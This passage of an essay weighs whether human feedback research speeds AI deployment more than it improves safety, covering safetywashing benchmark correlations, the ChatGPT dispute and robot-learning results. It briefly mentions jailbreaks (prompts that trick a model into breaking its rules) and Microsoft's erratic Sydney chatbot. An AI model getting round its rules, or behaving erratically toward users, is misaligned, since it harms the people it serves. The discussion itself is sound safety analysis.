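In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues tried to measure how much safety and capability overlap. For each of 26 chat models, they combined results on a dozen capability tests into one score, then checked how closely those scores tracked the models' results on safety benchmarks. On two benchmarks of human preference, the correlations were 78.7% and 62.1%. Capability tests correlated with one another at 67.5% on average, so the preference benchmarks behaved much like additional capability tests.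 A company could raise its result by training a bigger model and then advertise the rise as progress in safety, which Ren and colleagues call safetywashing. Two benchmarks that researchers use to study how to oversee stronger AI also correlated with capability, at 77.7% and 88.8%. Progress on overseeing stronger AI may therefore be just as hard to separate from capability, which is a problem for the claim that human feedback research helps prepare for that work.

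Correlations across finished models show what a benchmark tracks, but not what happens to one model, or one robot, when its developers add human feedback. Ren and colleagues also distrust verbal arguments on either side, including ones like Critch's. They found that scores on older tests of resistance to misleading text mostly rose with capability, while scores for resistance to jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into breaking its rules) fell, although people had defended both kinds of test in similar words. Someone applying their approach to robots would give no safety credit to a paper that reports only how often raters prefer the new policy. They would look for a measure such as the force of accidental contact with people, then check that it doesn't simply improve whenever the robot gets better at its job.

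### The dispute over ChatGPT

Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, made the largest claim about harm in the comments under Christiano's defence of his work. He argued that human feedback was roughly the only difference between OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT, released in November 2022, and the earlier model GPT-3, and that ChatGPT had set off a race between Google and Microsoft. He valued ChatGPT's effect at about $10 billion of extra investment in AI, and credited most of its success to human feedback.

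Christiano thought ChatGPT would have caused nearly the same stir if OpenAI had trained it to imitate good conversations. It ran on a better underlying model than GPT-3, it was easy to use, and the public had not noticed how much language models had improved. He argued that people would have noticed anyway, probably when GPT-4 came out.

Habryka put total investment in AI at $200 billion to $500 billion a year, so an extra $10 billion would be an increase of 2% to 5%. Christiano said he could probably agree with that, but they disagreed about the effect of the increase. Christiano guessed that it might bring forward AI of broadly human ability by one or two weeks, or by less than a week if the extra money lasted only a year. Habryka expected much of the money to go directly into building such systems and guessed 8 to 16 weeks. Apart from the timing, he worried that more companies had entered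 the race and would be harder to regulate.

Christiano separately guessed that his own work on human feedback and early language models from 2017 to 2020 sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent over that period, and shortened the time to powerful AI by a few days. These numbers are consistent, since 0.3% of four years is a little over four days. His estimate and Habryka's can both be right, because Christiano was estimating one researcher's contribution, while Habryka was estimating the effect of a product that appeared almost two years after Christiano had left OpenAI. Christiano called his own numbers wild guesses, and Habryka's have little more support.

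Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, seemed to offer some evidence a few weeks later. It behaved so erratically that Habryka called it economically unviable, and he believed, based on someone else's guess, that Microsoft had trained it without RL from human feedback. Another participant blamed poor training data, because other models without such feedback did not repeat themselves as Sydney did. One product with an undisclosed training method cannot settle the question, but Sydney's case fits a suggestion from the same discussion that companies decide whether to release a chatbot largely by how well they can stop it from misbehaving.

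None of these sums applies to robots. By one estimate, ChatGPT reached 100 million monthly users within two months, which was possible because each new user needed only a browser. Somebody has to build, ship and repair every additional robot, so better training alone could hardly lead to adoption that fast and on that scale.

### "It would have happened anyway"

Part of Christiano's defence is that other people would have developed human feedback methods once they mattered commercially. One critic replied that if the methods were coming anyway, Christiano's work achieved nothing for safety, and if they were not, he is responsible for what companies did with them. Habryka made a related complaint that colleagues had defended their work by saying nobody else was likely to do it.

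Christiano replied that most science matters by making things happen sooner and in a different way. The critic is right that benefits and harms both arrive sooner, but the earlier date can matter more for one than for the other. Suppose the 2017 experiments brought the method forward by two years. Safety researchers gained two years to study its failures, while companies gained little if their models were still too weak to sell. Christiano says his team did the work before it was a big deal commercially.

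This reply holds only if safety researchers used their head start, and Christiano concedes a good deal on this point. He had expected more advanced methods, such as having two AI systems debate in front of a human judge, to become interesting on fairly small language models, but they needed models about a hundred times larger. The objection he finds most compelling is that researchers could therefore have waited for others to develop human feedback and meanwhile worked on approaches that suit smaller models.

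He also argues, without relying on the head start, that holding back human feedback would have led people to underestimate AI for longer. Investment would then have jumped more abruptly when they realized what it could do. He thinks this would have undone most of what the delay gained.

In robotics, feedback research probably no longer has a head start on commercial interest. Amin and colleagues trained their laundry-folding robots at a company, Physical Intelligence. Christiano's defence of his early work is therefore a weaker justification for improving feedback methods today.

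### Two models of when firms ship

Before Habryka and Christiano argued about how soon products arrive, Critch and Christiano had disagreed, in the comments under Critch's post, about how dependable products are when they arrive. They were discussing robustness research, which tries to keep AI systems working when conditions differ from those in training. Their disagreement applies to human feedback by analogy, because feedback can also make a product more dependable.

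Christiano suspected Critch of assuming that firms release a technology once its reliability reaches a fixed level, and Critch agreed that this was more or less his view. Critch wrote that reliability dominates such decisions so strongly that progress on it "mostly just moves deployment-day a bit earlier in time". He wanted people to stop expecting much direct benefit from robustness research, but he didn't want them to fear it for speeding up deployment. Christiano found it more plausible that firms weigh several qualities together, for example by releasing a product when the sum of its reliability and speed reaches a threshold.

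A hypothetical household robot illustrates the difference. Today it has 80 mishaps, such as a broken plate, per 1,000 chores, and it completes two chores an hour. Each year its engineers halve the mishap rate and increase its speed by one chore an hour. A new feedback method cuts the mishap rate from 80 to 20 without changing the speed.

In Critch's model, the firm ships once mishaps fall to 10 per 1,000 chores. The new method cuts the time to reach that rate from three years (80, 40, 20, 10) to one (20, 10).

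Christiano's model can be illustrated with a points system. Reliability earns 2 points at 80 mishaps and one more each time the mishap rate halves, so 10 mishaps earns 5 points. Speed earns one point for each chore per hour. The firm ships when its total reaches 10. Without the new method, it has 2 points for reliability and 2 for speed today, gains two points a year in total, and ships after three years with 5 for each. The new method adds two reliability points, so the firm starts with 4 for reliability and 2 for speed, and ships after two years with 6 for reliability and 4 for speed.

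| | Ships after | Mishaps per 1,000 chores at launch | Chores per hour at launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old method, either model | 3 years | 10 | 5 |
| New method, fixed reliability | 1 year | 10 | 3 |
| New method, reliability plus speed | 2 years | 5 | 4 |

The launch comes earlier under both models, so Critch's complaint still applies under Christiano's. But under Christiano's model, society loses one year for making laws and treaties instead of two, and households get a robot that breaks half as many plates per chore.

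The two models are also ends of one scale. Let the firm ship when $R + wS$ reaches its threshold, where $R$ is reliability, $S$ is speed and $w$ is the weight the firm puts on speed. If reliability normally grows by $a$ points a year and speed by $b$, a method that adds $g$ points of reliability changes the launch as follows:

$$\text{years earlier} = \frac{g}{a+wb}, \qquad \text{extra reliability at launch} = g\,\frac{wb}{a+wb}.$$

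Setting $w=0$ gives Critch's model and $w=1$ gives Christiano's. If $w=0.25$ and the threshold is set so that the old robot still ships after three years, the new robot launches 1.6 years earlier, with about 7.6 mishaps per 1,000 chores. The models agree if speed has stopped improving ($b=0$), because waiting then improves only reliability.

Economists have given some reasons to doubt the extreme case, $w=0$. According to *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), firms that build on an AI model bear costs when it fails, so its provider can charge them more for a safer one. A family that has to replace the plates its robot breaks might likewise pay more for a careful robot, which would give the manufacturer a reason to go beyond the minimum.

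Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three AI labs racing one another and finds that they respond to more productive safety research by speeding up, which cancels part of the safety gain. Making safety research 25% more productive would reduce the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 63% if the labs kept their pace, but because they speed up, it falls only to 66%. Across the improvements Gan tried, the faster race cancelled 26% to 34% of the safety gain. If the labs held strictly to a fixed level of reliability, they would cancel all of it. The inputs are illustrative, and safety research in this model adds nothing to capability. Feedback research does add to capability, so labs might cancel more of its benefit.

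Firms could also use the gain to give robots riskier jobs. *Notes on risk compensation* suggests that human feedback may be making some AI labs comfortable with releasing more capable, and so perhaps more dangerous, models. Similarly, a household robot's manufacturer might see fewer broken plates and let the robot use the stove. The robot might still have 10 mishaps per 1,000 chores, but one of them could now be a fire. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model web app for AI governance* describes a model of competition, by Robert Trager and colleagues, in which companies' products can be as risky after a safety breakthrough as before.

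Deployment records could show which of these things firms do. If Critch is right, a manufacturer's successive robots should have similar mishap rates at launch, whatever methods trained them, and better methods should shorten development times. If Christiano is right, robots trained with better methods should have fewer mishaps at launch, and among robots launched at the same threshold, the slower ones should be more reliable. A regulator's minimum standard could produce the first pattern even if manufacturers would otherwise trade reliability against speed, so the records would need to cover places with different rules.

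Software updates would make a cleaner test, because the hardware and the homes stay the same. Suppose an update halves the mishap rate of robots already in use. A manufacturer that cares only about keeping mishaps at a fixed rate would soon raise the robots' speed until the rate returned to its old level, while one that weighs both safety and speed would keep part of the improvement. Researchers would need mishap rates and working speeds from before and after each update. They would also need the list of chores the manufacturer allowed, because with a longer list, the rate could stay the same even if the robot had become more dangerous.

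## What human feedback has added to robot manipulation

Researchers have measured how much human feedback raises the success rates and working speed of robots still in development, on jobs such as folding laundry, making espresso and peeling apples. The gains are often large, but the results closest to everyday use come from success labels and corrections. Comparisons, the kind of feedback that started the dispute, have also improved robot arms, but so far mainly in laboratories.

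### Laundry, espresso and cardboard boxes

At the Robotics: Science and Systems conference in July 2026, Amin and colleagues presented RECAP, a method that lets a robot controlled by a vision-language-action (VLA) model learn from practice. A VLA model is a large pretrained network that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot actions. Theirs had already learned from tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations on many kinds of robot. When such a model only imitates, its small errors lead it into situations the demonstrations never covered, where it makes larger ones. During practice with RECAP, people label whether each attempt succeeded and correct mistakes in some of them, but they don't compare attempts with each other.

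RECAP turns the success label into a reward:

$$r_t = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{at the last step of a success,} \\ -C_{\text{fail}} & \text{at the last step of a failure,} \\ -1 & \text{at every other step,} \end{cases}$$

where $C_{\text{fail}}$ is a large penalty. A successful attempt that takes 400 steps therefore scores about −400, which beats a successful attempt of 600 steps, and a failure scores far worse than either.

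That reward says how a whole attempt went, but not which part of it went well. To find out, the researchers train a second, smaller network, the value function $V$. It takes the current camera images and the instruction, and predicts how much reward is still to come. In an attempt that is going to succeed, that is minus the number of steps left. The software then works out an advantage for each short stretch of $N$ steps:

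$$A = (r_t + \dots + r_{t+N-1}) + V(o_{t+N}) - V(o_t).$$

Suppose a robot is halfway through folding a shirt and the value function predicts 300 more steps, so $V = -300$. The next 50 steps give a total reward of −50. If the function then predicts 230 more steps, the advantage is $-50 - 230 + 300 = 20$, because the robot is 20 steps further along than predicted. If a sleeve has crumpled and the prediction is instead 320 steps, the advantage is −70.

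In the last stage, the software adds the words "Advantage: positive" to the model's input if the advantage of an action is above a threshold set for the task, and "Advantage: negative" otherwise. The model then learns to reproduce every recorded action, good or bad, given its label. The bad actions serve as examples of what the negative label means. When the robot is working, its input always contains "Advantage: positive", so it produces the kind of action that went with those words in training. It does not need the value function at that point.

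Amin and colleagues always count operators' corrections as positive, without doing the calculation. They accept that this is imperfect, since an operator's move is not always the best one and taking over can disrupt the task. After each round of practice they retrain both networks from their pretrained versions, which takes an average of about 200 hours on a high-end graphics processor. One round was often enough for a clear improvement.

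Tests of RECAP used a pair of fixed arms on jobs that take 5 to 15 minutes. Compared with the same model trained further on demonstrations, RECAP more than doubled the number of successful jobs per hour on the two hardest tasks, making espresso and folding a varied pile of laundry, and roughly halved the failure rate. The final success rate was above 90% on every task except the varied laundry. The robot also made espresso for 13 hours without stopping, and spent more than two hours folding unfamiliar clothes in a home that was new to it.

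The effect of success labels is clearest in two experiments that used no corrections. In the first, which used T-shirts and shorts, two rounds of 300 attempts each raised throughput by 50%. In the second, the researchers laid a T-shirt flat in a position that the earlier policy often got wrong, and counted a fold as a success only if the collar ended up centred and facing up. After two rounds of 600 attempts, the robot succeeded 97% of the time.

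The reward behind these gains combined people's labels of whether a shirt was well folded with a penalty of −1 at every step, which engineers wrote to encourage speed. The earlier policy already folded T-shirts and shorts with a success rate close to the maximum, so most of the improvement on that task was in speed, and much of it probably came from the penalty.

The training method also mattered. When Amin and colleagues gave the same data to two established RL algorithms, both did much worse on T-shirts and shorts. Training only on demonstrations and corrections, without the robot's own attempts, also lowered throughput.

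This takes a lot of human work. Someone has to label every attempt, reset the shirt or box for the next one, and watch the attempts in which an operator may take over. Each round of box assembly had 600 unaided attempts and 360 with corrections, which would take 160 hours of robot time if every attempt ran to the ten-minute limit. By contrast, a person taught the simulated backflip of 2017 in less than an hour, because a simulator resets itself and runs without supervision.

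### Judging care and speed separately

With Freeform Preference Learning, Torne and colleagues get more out of each viewing than a single success label. Their raters watch two complete attempts side by side and pick the better one on each of several axes, such as speed, smoothness or hygiene. The reward model takes the name of the axis as text, together with the video, and gives the attempt a score on that axis. Its loss is

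$$\text{loss} = -\sum_{\text{pairs}} \sum_{k} \log \frac{1}{1 + e^{-s_k [R(\tau_1 \mid l_k) - R(\tau_2 \mid l_k)]}},$$

where $l_k$ is the name of axis $k$, $R(\tau \mid l_k)$ is the score of attempt $\tau$ on that axis, and $s_k$ is 1 if the rater preferred attempt 1 on that axis and −1 if the rater preferred attempt 2. Ties drop out. This is the Bradley–Terry loss again, with one term for each axis. Because the axis is a piece of text, answers about "speed" can also help the model score "efficiency".

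Suppose a robot lays a table slowly and gently in attempt 1, and quickly and roughly in attempt 2. If the reward model scores the attempts 2 and 0 for care, and 0 and 2 for speed, it predicts each answer with 88% confidence, and each adds only 0.13 to the loss. A model with one overall score cannot represent both differences. If half the raters choose each attempt, its loss is lowest when it scores them equally, so it learns nothing about care or speed.

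The policy, another VLA model, then trains on all the attempts, with each attempt's scores written into its instruction. The instruction for an attempt that plated toast badly might include "speed: 0.5" and "hygiene: −2.1". After training, the researchers write high scores into the instruction to get good behaviour.

They tried this with a single arm on four real tasks, and compared it with imitation and with ordinary comparisons, in which raters gave one overall verdict per pair. The ordinary comparisons in this table had about as many answers to learn from as the axis method:

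| Training | Set table | Plate toast | Fold shorts | Cube in bowl | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of demonstrations | 0.68 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| Imitation, with successful attempts added | 0.65 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.37 |
| Ordinary comparisons | 0.77 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.19 | 0.34 |
| Comparisons on separate axes | 0.94 | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.81 | 0.75 |

The axis method beat the next best average by 38 percentage points, while ordinary comparisons were no better overall than imitation with successful attempts added. The toast task shows why. In one attempt the robot might pick up the toast with its gripper, which is unhygienic, and in another it might use the spatula properly but drop the toast. Raters had no good way to say which was better overall. Each of the axis method's separate questions also took only a little over half as long to answer as an overall verdict,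 because a rater watches a pair once and answers several questions about it.

The cube task accounts for part of the 38 points. It tests whether a user can tell the trained robot which of three bowls to use by asking for a high score on that bowl. An overall verdict can't specify a bowl, so robots trained with the other methods placed the cube almost at random. Without this task, the averages are 0.73 for the axis method and 0.40 for the better kind of imitation, a gain of 33 points. Raters chose their own axes only on the toast task, where they came up with 41 different labels; the researchers fixed the axes in advance for the other three tasks.

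Each score comes from about 20 trials. If a robot succeeds in a share $p$ of $n$ trials, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}},$$

and the true success rate usually lies within about two standard errors of $p$. For 14 successes in 20, the standard error is 0.10, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 50% to 90%. On the toast task, the axis method's 40-point lead over the better kind of imitation has a 95% interval of about 12 to 68 points. On the shorts, its 25-point lead over ordinary comparisons has an interval from −5 to 55, so that lead could be luck. (The scores for setting the table must include partial credit, because their standard errors are too small for 20 pass-or-fail trials.)

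Averaged over four tasks, the 38-point gain has a narrower interval of about 26 to 50 points. The method therefore almost certainly helped on these tasks, but the size of the gain on any one of them is very uncertain. These intervals account only for chance variation in the trials. Training the same policy again might give somewhat different results, and the researchers repeated the training only in simulation, where they ran everything three times.

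The simulated tasks also included a version of the advantage conditioning used in RECAP:

| Training | Two objects (success rate) | Right peg (throughput) | Left peg (throughput) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of demonstrations | 0.04 | 0.71 | 0.25 |
| Imitation, with successful attempts added | 0.09 | 0.71 | 0.00 |
| Advantage conditioning | 0.17 | 0.75 | 0.08 |
| Axis scores, used to weight imitation | 0.18 | 0.83 | 0.09 |
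| Ordinary comparisons | 0.73–0.79 | 0.67–0.73 | 0.74–0.78 |
| Comparisons on separate axes | 0.84 | 1.19 | 1.24 |

The study's best evidence for ordinary comparisons comes from the two-object task, in which the robot has to put a piece of bread and then a can into the correct boxes without dropping either. Ordinary comparisons scored 0.73 to 0.79, against 0.17 for advantage conditioning. Both methods trained the policy in the same way, so the difference comes from the signal each used. Few of the recorded attempts were complete successes, so nearly all of them had the same success label, while a comparison could still rank an attempt that dropped one object above an attempt that dropped both. The axis method scored 0.84, but with a standard error of 0.09, that is too close to the ordinary comparisons' scores to show that it is better.

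The test by Torne and colleagues does not show that comparisons outperform RECAP. They trained a small network from scratch, without the large pretrained model and operator corrections that RECAP relies on, and did not try advantage conditioning on the real arm. RECAP also starts from a policy that already succeeds fairly often, which makes success labels much more informative.

In the peg task, the robot must put a nut on the right-hand peg quickly, but the demonstrations were fast only for the left-hand peg. Learning from ordinary comparisons did no better than imitation, with throughput of 0.67 to 0.73 against 0.71. It made the robot more likely to succeed, but also slower. The axis method learned speed and peg choice separately, and could then combine fast placement with the right-hand peg. The same policy could also switch to the left peg on request.

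All such results call for caution, because what people's judgements add to a robot depends heavily on how the software uses them. In the table, weighting imitation by the axis scores reached only 0.18 on the two-object task, compared with 0.84 for the axis method itself, even though both used the same kind of reward model trained on the same kind of answers.

### Corrections as a kind of preference

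Metz and colleagues turned computer-generated corrections into preferences in simulation. Two other methods use people's corrections in a similar way on real robot arms, and both learn from the mistake as well as the correction.

Xia, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Robotic Policy Learning via Human-assisted Action Preference Optimization*, mark the operator's actions as desirable and the robot's last ten steps before the takeover as undesirable. They do not need matched pairs, which are hard to get from a real robot because nobody can put the world back exactly as it was and try the other action. For each action, their software calculates

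$$r(o,a) = \log \frac{\pi(a \mid o)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid o)},$$

which compares how likely the action is under the new policy $\pi$ and under the policy before this round of training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Training pushes $r$ up for desirable actions and down for undesirable ones, with a limit that keeps the new policy from drifting too far.

The VLA models in this study choose movements from a list of discrete codes, much as a language model chooses words. Two codes can count as completely different answers even if they stand for nearly the same movement. The researchers therefore measure the physical distance between movements. They give more weight to desirable actions that the policy still gets badly wrong, and to undesirable actions that it comes close to making.

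In simulation, 50 attempts with corrections per task raised average success on four tasks from 40.5% to 48%. Imitating the corrections gave 39%, slightly worse than no further training. On a real arm that had to fit a square piece onto a stick, the method raised success from 65% to 85%. Each figure comes from 20 trials, so that gain alone could be luck (its confidence interval runs from about −6 to 46 points). But the method also did better in three other conditions, in which the researchers moved the stick, changed its colour or changed the tablecloth. Over all four conditions, success rose from 25 to 45 trials in 80, a gain of 25 points with an interval of about 10 to 40. Imitating the corrections succeeded in 22 of 80.

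Mo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *OHP-RL*, do form pairs. When the operator takes over, their software records the operator's action $a_p$ as preferred and the action the robot was about to take, $a_w$, as rejected. It adds this term to the policy's loss:

$$\beta(s)\,\big(\lVert a - a_p \rVert - \lVert a - a_w \rVert\big).$$

Reducing the term moves the policy's action $a$ towards the operator's choice and away from the rejected one. The factor $\beta(s)$, between 0 and 1, sets how much the preference counts in situation $s$. Training raises it where the operator's action still looks better than the robot's current one and lowers it towards zero where nobody took over. The robot also learns by ordinary RL, with an image classifier automatically giving a reward of 1 for success.

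On a real arm, the resulting policies rang a bell in 100% of tests, pushed a ball to its target in 70% and moved a sandbag in 68%. The best of five other methods achieved 100%, 46% and 66%. Mo and colleagues don't report how many trials they ran, so the sandbag result is best treated as a tie, and even the lead with the ball is hard to assess.

Two variations on the experiment are more informative. When trained on preferences without the success reward, the robot rang the bell only 34% of the time, so the preferences supplemented that reward but could not replace it. In another test, operators moved the sandbag robot to a safe place instead of showing it the right movement. Success fell from 68% to 52% with the preference method, but from 66% to 30% with the closest competitor, which imitates corrections more directly. This suggests that a robot can learn from an operator who knows what is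 going wrong but not how to do the job.

The bell task also hints at a gain in safety. The arm has to press from above, because a push from the side can knock the bell over, and operators intervened when it strayed from that path. Policies trained without the preference term often moved sideways near the bell, while those trained with it came straight down. The example is small, but it shows operators teaching the arm a way of moving that the success reward did not specify.

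### Rating a peeled apple

Peeling fruit with a knife has no clear standard of success, since a peel can be thin but broken, or long but thick. In *How to Peel with a Knife*, Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026) first trained a robot arm on 50 to 200 demonstrations per vegetable or fruit, each a single stroke of the knife. One expert then labelled the demonstrations using ratings rather than pairwise comparisons, giving each stroke an overall score from 0 to 9 and sorting the thickness of the peel into categories for every half-second.

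The researchers trained a reward model on a weighted mixture of the two labels. They then froze the original policy and trained a small network to adjust the robot's movements. The network learned by imitating the existing demonstrations, with much more weight on the highly rated parts. The robot did no further practice.

If any score above 3 counts as a success, the success rate rose from 60% to 100% on apples and from 80% to 100% on potatoes. Each figure comes from only five trials, so the improvement was two more successful peels for apples and one more for potatoes. If the extra training had made no difference, chance alone would have put both apple failures among the original policy's five trials 22% of the time, and the single potato failure among its five trials 50% of the time.

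The average scores are better evidence, because they use the full scale. They rose from 3.8 to 7.1 on apples and from 5.9 to 7.3 on potatoes. On apples, thickness labels alone left the average at 3.8 and overall scores alone lowered it to 1.4, so the improvement required both. However, the scores reflect one expert's rubric. Lin and colleagues say they did not try to model differences between users, and someone making apple pie might not care about a long, unbroken peel.

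### Learning across a fleet

A single robot gathers experience slowly and needs a person to look after it, so several companies and laboratories pool the experience of many robots that share one policy. *Learning while Deploying* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) used 16 two-armed robots on eight tasks, including restocking shelves, brewing tea and mixing cocktails. People labelled whether attempts succeeded and took over when a robot needed help. The system updates the policy and sends the robots new versions while they work, whereas RECAP collects a batch of attempts before retraining.

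After four hours of practice across the fleet, or about 60 hours of robot time, the average score was 0.95, compared with 0.76 for imitation and 0.85 for a version of RECAP. On the four long tasks, which take three to five minutes each, the scores were 0.91 after practice, 0.68 for imitation and 0.77 for the version of RECAP. Training on 652 hours of earlier recordings, about half of them demonstrations, had already brought the overall average to 0.88, so the practice added the last 0.07.

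Wang and colleagues describe 0.95 as an average success rate, but the long tasks are scored step by step. A step scores 1 if the robot does it cleanly, 0.5 if it needs a second try or makes a small mistake, and 0 if it fails. A score of 0.91 could mean that the robot finished every task but needed a second try at about one step in six. It could also mean that the robot failed 9% of the steps outright. If those failures were independent, it would complete all the steps of a six-step drink only 57% of the time ($0.91^6$).

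The comparison with RECAP also needs care because Wang and colleagues adapted it to train one policy for all eight tasks, while its developers train a separate policy for each. They also gave RECAP only unaided attempts for practice, while their own method had human corrections as well. Some of the ten-point difference may therefore come from the extra human help.

*Learning from Fleet Experience* (October 2026) describes an attempt to reduce that help. People first train the policy with demonstrations and corrections. After that, they only label attempts and reset the scene while as many as 96 robots practise. When an attempt fails, the software takes up to three seconds of video and joint positions from just before the end and searches all the robots' successful attempts for the most similar moments. The policy then trains more often on what the successful robots did in those moments. For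 example, if one robot keeps fumbling a phone as it goes into its box, the policy trains more on the other robots' successful placements.

Final success rates on five tasks ranged from 93.3% to 99.2%, over 120 trials per task on two robots that were not used to collect the training data. Success at packing a phone rose from 79.2% to 98.3%. The confidence intervals for those two rates are about 71% to 85% and 94% to nearly 100%, so this gain is much more certain than any measured over 20 trials. Larger fleets generally learned more in the same time, although they also collected more data. The success labels identified which attempts were worth copying, and people did not have to demonstrate any new movements.

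A company can collect more of this feedback as it adds robots, and giving yes-or-no labels takes less skill than steering a robot arm to correct a mistake. The feedback discourages careless behavior only when that behavior causes a failure that someone labels. Wang and colleagues list the lack of explicit safety modeling during execution as a limitation of their system.

### Which results have left the laboratory

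The studies differ both in what people did and in where the robots worked. All of them also used demonstrations at some stage.

| Study | Human feedback during improvement | Where the robots worked |
|---|---|---|
| Amin and colleagues | Success labels and corrections | Test stations, a home and a factory |
| Wang and colleagues | Success labels and corrections | A fleet of 16 robots, in timed experiments |
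| *Learning from Fleet Experience* | Success labels | A training fleet of up to 96 robots |
| Xia and colleagues | Corrections, treated as good and bad actions | Simulation and one laboratory task |
| Mo and colleagues | Corrections, turned into pairs | Three laboratory tasks |
| Lin and colleagues | Ratings and thickness labels from one expert | Laboratory peeling |
| Torne and colleagues | Comparisons on separate axes | Simulation and four laboratory tasks |

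Only Amin and colleagues report work outside a test setting. Their robots folded laundry in a home and assembled boxes that a factory used for packaging. They consider success rates above 90% high enough for such jobs, and for making espresso in an office. That may be true where someone nearby can deal with failures. At 90%, a robot that makes 50 drinks a day would spoil five of them. A 13-hour run also cannot show how often the robot would need repairs or human help over a year.

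Comparisons have not yet made the same step. The effort of collecting them is unlikely to be the main reason, because Torne and colleagues needed only 239 to 325 pairs of recordings for each real task. Success labels and corrections fit more easily into a working day. Someone already has to check whether a box is usable, and an operator who frees a stuck robot gets the job finished and also produces training data. Comparing two finished boxes is an extra task, worthwhile only if it teaches the robot something a success label can't, such as setting down plates gently. In the table-setting experiment, the robots that learned from success labels put the items in the right places but often dropped the plates.

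## What comparisons have added to walking, wearable robots, vehicles and aircraft

Comparisons ought to be more useful for machines that walk, drive or fly than for robot arms. A box assembled by a robot arm is either usable or not, but a machine can reach its destination and still move badly, and a success label misses most of the difference between moving well and moving badly. Comparisons have worked well for exoskeletons, where the wearer can feel whether a step is comfortable. Simulated walking robots are a more common test, but a program often makes the comparisons in place of a person, which limits what the results can show.

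### Simulated walking with fewer answers

In 2017, Christiano and colleagues used 700 human comparisons per task. Much of the later research aims to get more out of each answer. *PEBBLE* (2021), by Kimin Lee, Laura Smith and Pieter Abbeel, made two changes to the training loop. Before anyone answers a question, the robot practises moving in as many different ways as it can, so the first clips show varied behaviour instead of random twitching. Each time the reward model changes, the software recalculates the reward for all stored experience, so the policy can keep learning from old attempts. Both changes helped a simulated four-legged robot learn to walk from 1,400 answers. People also used the method to teach behaviours with no written reward, including a Hopper backflip from 50 comparisons, compared with 900 for the 2017 backflip.

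A program gave the 1,400 walking answers by checking which clip had collected more of a hidden written reward. Human judges, unlike such a program, can get bored or confused, so in 2021 the same three researchers and Anca Dragan published B-Pref, a benchmark whose programs make random mistakes, skip some questions and give more weight to the end of a clip.

Another way to reduce labelling is to reuse answers about other tasks. Joey Hejna and Dorsa Sadigh tried this in 2022 with few-shot preference learning, which trains a reward model on many tasks so that it adapts quickly to a new one. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *PrefO2O* that this still takes roughly 10,000 answers spread over ten earlier tasks, then hundreds or thousands more on the new one.

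Their own method needs no answers on the new task. People first compare 100 pairs of clips on each of a few related tasks. When the robot starts the new task, the software takes each new pair of clips and looks for old pairs that differ in a similar way. The old pairs then vote on which new clip is better. The software trusts the result less if the vote is split, or if the new pair is unlike anything in the old data. It gives each borrowed label the weight

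$$w = p \times e^{-D/\bar D},$$

where $p$ is the winning share of the vote, $D$ measures how unfamiliar the new pair is, and $\bar D$ is the average of that measure over the old pairs. If 80% of the vote goes to one clip and the new pair is as unfamiliar as an average old one, the weight is $0.8 \times 0.37$, or about 0.29.

Wang, Zhao and colleagues report that the method matched or beat training on true rewards across their tasks. Only one of those tasks was walking, and it was simulated. This was a fairly easy transfer, because people had labelled standing and running for the same two-legged robot, and walking lies between the two. The tests on a real robot involved only an arm.

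Taranovic, Celik and colleagues (2026), in *PAWS*, work on a different weakness. A comparison can show that one clip is better, but not which step made it better. If a reward model has learned that a four-step clip is worth 8, it could assign 2 to every step or 8 to the last one, and both would fit the answer equally well. Most methods nevertheless use the model's scores for single steps to train the policy. PAWS uses only the score for a whole segment. The policy learns to imitate recorded segments, and each segment $\tau$ has the weight

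$$w(\tau) = e^{A(\tau)/\lambda},$$

where $A(\tau)$ is the learned score and $\lambda$ sets how selective the training is. The researchers choose $\lambda$ by deciding how many segments should effectively count:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{(\sum_i w_i)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

Suppose four segments have scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1. With $\lambda = 1$, the best segment gets most of the weight and $n_{\text{eff}}$ is about 2.1. With $\lambda = 3$, $n_{\text{eff}}$ is about 3.5, so the policy imitates all four almost equally. A small $\lambda$ helps when there are many answers, but with only a few it leaves the policy too little to learn from.

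With 500 comparisons, one version of PAWS earned more reward than plain imitation on all four simulated walkers. It scored 882 on the Ant, where imitation scored 593, and 1,023 on the two-legged Walker2d, where imitation scored 266. With 50 comparisons, most of the advantage disappeared. In Taranovic and colleagues' own results for the Half-Cheetah with 50 comparisons, one version scored 810 and plain imitation scored 1,019, although they write that both versions of PAWS beat every rival method with either 50 or 500 comparisons.

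| Year | Method | Walking task | Comparisons | Who answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Christiano and colleagues | Several simulated robots | 700 per task | People |
| 2021 | *PEBBLE* | Four-legged robot | 1,400 | A program |
| 2026 | Taranovic and colleagues | Four simulated walkers | 50 or 500 per task | A trained policy |
| 2026 | Wang, Zhao and colleagues | Two-legged robot | 200 on related tasks, none on walking | People |

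Training began differently in these studies, so the numbers don't show a steady fall in the number of answers needed to teach a robot to walk. The 2017 robots began with random movements. The PAWS policies learned from recordings of four other policies, one of which already walked well, so they needed answers only to tell good recordings from bad ones.

Who or what answers the questions matters even more. In PAWS, the questions about walking were answered by a policy that had learned to walk by ordinary RL, so somebody had already written an adequate reward. Ten people also answered questions for PAWS, but about robot arms that pressed a button or opened a door. Each person made 50 comparisons per task, and success with the door rose from 74% with imitation to 86%. An experiment in which a program answers from a written reward measures how few answers a method needs to recover that reward.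 It cannot show that people's answers would improve on the written reward, and engineers already train good walking controllers on written rewards.

### Exoskeletons and the comfort of the wearer

An exoskeleton is a motorised frame that moves with a person's body, or moves the body itself. Atalante, built by the company Wandercraft, has 12 motorised joints and walks for people who cannot. Engineers can write down the conditions that keep it upright, but they have no formula for comfort. The usual substitute is how much energy the wearer uses, which doesn't work for Atalante because its wearer does not need to make any effort. Tucker, Novoseller and colleagues (2019) measured energy use anyway in *Preference-Based Learning for Exoskeleton Gait Optimization*, but the measurements did not indicate which gaits people liked.

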